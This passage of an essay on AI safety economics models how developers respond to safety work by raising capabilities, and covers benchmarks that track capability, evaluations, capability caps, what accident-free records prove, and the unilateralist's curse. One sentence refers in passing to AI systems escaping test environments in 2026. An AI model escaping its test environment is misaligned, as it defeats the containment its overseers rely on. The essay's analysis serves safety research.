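Misjudgement is also more dangerous when there are several developers, even if they aren't racing. The same reader pointed out that the developer who goes ahead is likely to be the one who expects the least risk. Suppose that five developers could each release a system that is too dangerous to be worth releasing, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe enough. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 67 per cent, even though no developer's judgement has got worse.

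### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can also overrate its progress on safety because its measurements are misleading. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure anything distinct from general ability. For their main results, they combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models on those tests. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their capability ranking.

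Scores on many of the safety tests closely followed general capability. The correlation was 79 per cent for MT-Bench, a test of conversation that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, and 62 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 68 per cent with one another. The MT-Bench score was also closely related to the computing power used in training. A company could therefore raise such a score simply by training a bigger model.

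Suppose we extend the basic model so that the developer judges its safety by a score equal to its real safety work plus half its current capabilities. With S = 4 and k = 1, it starts at the correct choice, C = 3. The score is 5.5, so the developer raises C to 4.5. That raises the score to 6.25, so the developer raises C to 5.25, and this continues until C settles at 6. Survival falls from 47 to 22 per cent, even though the amount of real safety work hasn't changed.

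This misjudgement makes real safety work backfire more. If S doubles to 8, capabilities rise to 14 and survival falls to 17 per cent, a proportional loss of 22 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for a developer that judges correctly. If capabilities counted fully towards the score instead of at half weight, they would rise without limit.

The figure of one-half is invented, and the study does not provide a real one. It measured how scores correlate across models and did not ask developers how much they trust the scores. Some of the overlap between capability and safety scores may be genuine, since Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents, though such systems can do more harm in the wrong hands. The sample also ranged from very small models to some of the largest open models of the time. Developers usually compare one strong model with the next, and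 the link could be much weaker across that narrower range.

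## How can a mistaken belief about safety be corrected?

When a developer overrates its safety, correcting the belief can raise its chance of survival much more than additional safety work. The developer with k = 1 and S = 4 that acts as if it had 8 units chooses C = 7, and its chance of survival is 17 per cent. If it learns that it has only 4 units, it cuts C to 3 and survival rises to 47 per cent. If outsiders instead double its safety work and it still overestimates that work by a factor of two, survival falls to 15 per cent. In the basic model, no further amount of safety work would raise survival to 47 per cent, because survival falls towards 14 per cent as S grows.

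A ceiling on capabilities makes the comparison less one-sided. If C cannot exceed 10, safety work alone can get the overconfident developer to 47 per cent, but only if S rises from 4 to more than 13. Once S reaches 11, correcting the belief has no effect, because the developer reaches the ceiling with or without the correction.

Even partial persuasion improves survival. Each one-unit fall in perceived safety lowers C by one unit and multiplies survival by exp(1/S), a gain of 28 per cent when S is 4. If a developer's estimate of safety falls from 8 units to 6, halfway to the true value, survival rises to 29 per cent.

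Correction has less welcome effects on other mistaken developers. The table gives actual survival with k = 1.

| Developer's belief | S = 4, uncorrected | S = 4, corrected | S = 8, uncorrected | S = 8, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates safety twofold | 17% | 47% | 15% | 42% |
| Overrates safety by a constant 3 | 22% | 47% | 29% | 42% |
| Underrates safety by half | 78% | 47% | 69% | 42% |

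Correcting a developer's constant overestimate of safety immediately raises survival from 22 to 47 per cent. Later safety work then lowers survival from 47 to 42 per cent, whereas without the correction it would have raised survival from 22 to 29 per cent. The correction is still worth making, because the corrected developer is safer at both levels of S.

When the developer that underrates its safety learns the truth, the chance of survival falls by 31 percentage points. The developer would still want to know, because its expected utility rises from 1.56 to 1.89. Real people may react less strongly than the developer in the model. The circumcised men in Malawi who learned that they had some protection did not take more risk.

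### Evaluations

Trammell suggests that people who think a developer underestimates the risk of a given level of capabilities might show the developer that risk, for instance through evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves. An evaluation changes what the developer believes about S without changing S itself.

Evaluations can help even an unbiased developer. Suppose a developer with k = 1 thinks its safety work is equally likely to be worth 2 units or 6, and is right to be that unsure. Without a test, its best choice is a C of about 2.9. The chance of survival is then 24 per cent if the true figure is 2 and 62 per cent if it is 6, an average of 43 per cent. A test that reveals the true figure lets the developer choose C = 1 if the figure is 2 and C = 5 if it is 6. The chance of survival is then 61 per cent in the first case and 43 per cent in the second, which raises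 the average to 52 per cent.

A favourable test result leads the developer to take more risk, which is dangerous if the result is wrong. Suppose the test misses half of the bad cases and shows 6 units when there are 2. A developer that believes the result then chooses C = 5 in those cases, and its chance of survival in them is 8 per cent. Average survival drops to 39 per cent, which is worse than with no test.

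Guest and colleagues want outside auditors to understand that important problems may be hard to detect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) sets three conditions for a valid claim of reliability: a clear definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. The definition matters because a test that only counts right answers will miss invalid reasoning, which the paper treats as a failure even when the answer is right.

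The operating range matters even more for risk compensation, because developers respond to safety work by moving to systems outside the range in which anyone tested it. Take the accurate developer at S = 4 and C = 3, and suppose that a new technique doubles its safety work, but only for systems up to C = 3. If the developer knows about this limit, it stays at C = 3, and survival rises from 47 to 69 per cent. If it thinks the technique works everywhere, it goes on to C = 7, where the technique has no effect, and survival falls to 17 per cent, 52 percentage points lower than if it had known. Guest and colleagues recommend a norm that researchers say whether their work will remain helpful as systems become more capable.

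They also want developers to keep the ability to withdraw or restrict a system if serious problems are discovered. This is sensible where harm builds up slowly, but it does nothing against a catastrophe that happens all at once, as in the basic model.

### Publishing the gap, and capping capabilities

The commenter on Trammell's post who warned about overrated safety projects urged people to publicise how little such projects had achieved. Suppose a developer correctly believes that S = 4, and then a project doubles S to 8 but the developer thinks it has quadrupled. The developer chooses C = 15, and survival falls from 47 to 15 per cent. Publishing the true figure lowers C to 7 and raises survival to 42 per cent. The remaining fall from 47 per cent occurs even when the developer's beliefs are correct.

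Correcting a mistaken belief about a project's effect on safety requires someone to know the true effect. The people best placed to estimate it are often those who did the work, and they want the project to have succeeded. Critics have their own incentives, and a critic who understates the effect also leaves people with a mistaken belief.

A cap on capabilities, like the legal limit in the earlier example, works without persuading the developer. If a regulator holds the developer that overrates safety twofold to C = 3, survival is 47 per cent when S is 4. Doubling safety work then raises survival to 69 per cent, whereas it lowers survival to 42 per cent for the developer that has only learned the truth. Of the remedies Trammell mentions, a cap combined with safety work does best in his model.

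But a cap, like a licence, depends on the regulator's judgement. A regulator that shares the developer's values and its twofold error will set the cap at 7, which changes nothing. Even a well-informed regulator will come under pressure to raise the cap as safety improves. At S = 8, a developer held to C = 3 has an expected utility of 2.7 when it could have 3.3, and it can truthfully say that the system it wants is safer than it used to be. If the regulator accepts this argument and raises the cap each time safety improves, the cap will no longer prevent risk compensation.

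### Work that people underrate

According to Trammell, people who want to reduce risk should prefer safety work whose effectiveness developers will underestimate. Secret work would be the extreme case, though he doubts it is often possible.

Taken literally, the advice requires no deception. Someone choosing between two equally useful projects can pick the less impressive one, much as a car maker might improve the windscreen before the brakes. Honesty becomes an issue when people deliberately play down their results, or keep quiet when they see that a developer underrates its safety. Keeping quiet leaves the cautious developer in the table at 78 per cent instead of 47. It also leaves that developer worse off by its own values. This seems easier to defend when the catastrophe would also harm other people than when it would harm only the developer.

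Deliberate understatement is harder to defend, and it may not work for long. A developer that finds out safety researchers have been halving their figures may start doubling whatever they report. If the researchers then reported honestly, the developer would overestimate its safety by a factor of two, and at S = 4 its chance of survival would be 17 per cent.

Cautious figures can also mislead honest users. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022), a statistics paper on estimating the risk of events that have not yet happened, warns that deliberately pessimistic estimates may lead to worse decisions later, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose an old system fails in 2 per cent of uses, and a new one has had no failures in 100 uses. A pessimistic analyst might put the new system's risk at 3 per cent, the highest figure that fits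 the record reasonably well, and keep the old one. An analyst who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put it at about 1 per cent and switch.

### What a clean record proves

People learn how likely small accidents are because they have many of them. Suppose a machine jams once in 100 uses and its owner thinks it jams once in 200. After 1,000 uses, the owner will have seen about ten jams instead of the expected five. If the belief were right, ten or more jams would happen only about 3 per cent of the time, so the owner has good reason to give it up. If the machine jams once in a million uses and the owner again thinks it jams half as often, getting the same evidence takes ten million uses. People cannot learn from accidents in this way if the first one destroys everything.

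A run without accidents proves little about safety. If the risk per trial is *p*, the chance of *n* safe trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For more than 30 trials, this falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* safe trials cannot rule out risks below that figure with 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this 3/*n* rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. For example, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications may still have a complication rate of 3 per cent.

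By this rule NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe Shuttle flights to support its managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. At the 24 flights a year projected for 1990, that would have taken 12,500 years.

Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that such cars would have to cover millions of miles, and perhaps billions, to demonstrate their reliability. Smith (2018) quotes their central example in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

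By then the manufacturer would presumably have changed the cars. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes a related problem in robotics, where engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The current design therefore normally has no catastrophic failures on record, and engineers should interpret that record conservatively.

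Surviving a deployment can make an overconfident developer even more confident. Suppose a developer has deployed a system at C = 7 and thinks it equally likely that its safety work was worth 4 units or 8. Its chance of surviving was 17 per cent in the first case and 42 per cent in the second, so when nothing goes wrong, it should raise its confidence in the higher figure from 50 to 71 per cent. This reasoning is correct, but if the true figure is 4, only the survivors are left to update their beliefs, and they all move toward the wrong figure.

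A clean record may also mean that the test cannot detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before accepting that it found none. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or to fail once in 100 runs, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the test misses every failure. After 1,000 clean runs, the chance that the system is the dangerous one is still 9 per cent, and a million more clean runs will not reduce it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a few failures during testing can help an assessor become confident in the software, because they are evidence against the possibility that every run was bound to have the same result.

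People can still know something about rare risks. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, fairly objects to the mileage calculation on the grounds that nobody puts a vehicle on the road without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence. Suppose the risk is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. After 100 safe trials, an engineer who began undecided should be 73 per cent sure of the lower figure, while one who was already 90 per cent sure from studying the design should be 96 per cent sure. But most of the second engineer's confidence comes from studying the design, and if that study was wishful, the trials will hardly reveal it. For very high levels of reliability, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that operating experience alone can't make a convincing case, and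 that the other evidence would have to be very strong.

AI systems add a problem of scale because developers run so many copies. If a system goes badly wrong once in a million uses, 100,000 test runs will probably show no failures, but ten million uses after release will almost certainly produce one. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts that developers cannot rule out such failures in every copy, and recommends designs in which many systems would have to misbehave together for anything terrible to happen. Such designs are also more practical to test. Confirming a failure rate of 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, while confirming 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million if their failures are independent. Independence is hard to achieve, since two copies of one model are likely to share their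 faults.

People learn the most about safety from moderately serious accidents. *AI Safety*, the paper that compares AI to a doomed rock climber, considers the argument that a worse first fall may be useful, since the climber might ignore a short drop but would rethink her approach after breaking an ankle. This argument works only if the failure is bad enough to change minds and mild enough to survive. The paper suggests counting as a failure any event directly responsible for 10,000 deaths or more, which is a terrible amount of harm to suffer for a lesson. The escapes from test environments in 2026 provided lessons with far less harm.

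### Several developers who disagree

When any one of several developers can release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one decides whether it is released, so correcting the average belief is not enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a group whose members all want what is best for everyone but make random errors in judging a project's value. Their average estimate tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so in a larger group.

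In the model, each person's estimate is the true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, the project is harmful, but at least one of four people acting separately will go ahead with it about half the time. The table applies the same assumptions to five people under different rules.

| Rule | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
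| Anyone whose estimate is above 0 acts | 58% | over 99% |
| Anyone whose estimate is above 1 acts | 11% | 97% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 99% |

People can follow the second rule without communicating, as long as they know that others face the same choice. If good and bad projects are equally common and estimates are as noisy as Bostrom and colleagues assume, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

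Pooling estimates does best here because the errors are independent. If all five developers rely on the same benchmark and it inflates every estimate by 1, they will approve the harmful project half the time when they go by the average. The developers may also talk and still disagree, and sometimes the information is too dangerous to share. A vote among developers able to release a system today would leave out the most worried, because those that decided years ago not to build such systems have none to release.

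Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often done good, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession as a reason to reject their advice. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical objection seems weakest for catastrophes that could happen only once, because nobody could have lived to record the failures. Restraint also has a precedent in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975.

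Because of the curse, safety work can also help by bringing developers' estimates of safety into agreement. The reader who doubted that AI developers were holding back also argued that much technical safety work gives people a common picture of the risk, and that this matters most when developers are restrained and compensation is strong. Trammell's model supports this if the most capable system decides everyone's fate. Suppose three developers have S = 4 and k = 1 but believe that S is 2, 4 and 8. They choose C = 1, 3 and 7, and the highest of these gives the world a 17 per cent chance of survival. If a project doubles both S and every developer's estimate of it, the chance falls to 15 per cent. If the project instead doubles S and convinces all three that it is now 8, the chance rises to 42 per cent, even though developers who had judged S correctly from the start would have raised C enough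 to more than cancel the benefit of doubling S.

Agreement helps less if all three systems are dangerous and their risks add up. If the developers had believed they had 3, 4 and 5 units, their capabilities would have totalled 9, the same as if they had all known the truth. In that case the average error is what matters. Agreeing on a wrong figure doesn't help. If the other two had adopted the boldest developer's figure of 8 units while S was still 4, all three developers would have been reckless instead of one.

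Guest and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of parties able to act alone, for example by protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that reckless groups cannot steal and deploy the model. In the example of the harmful project, cutting the number of independent decision-makers from five to two halves the chance that somebody goes ahead, from 58 to 29 per cent, even if nobody's judgement improves.
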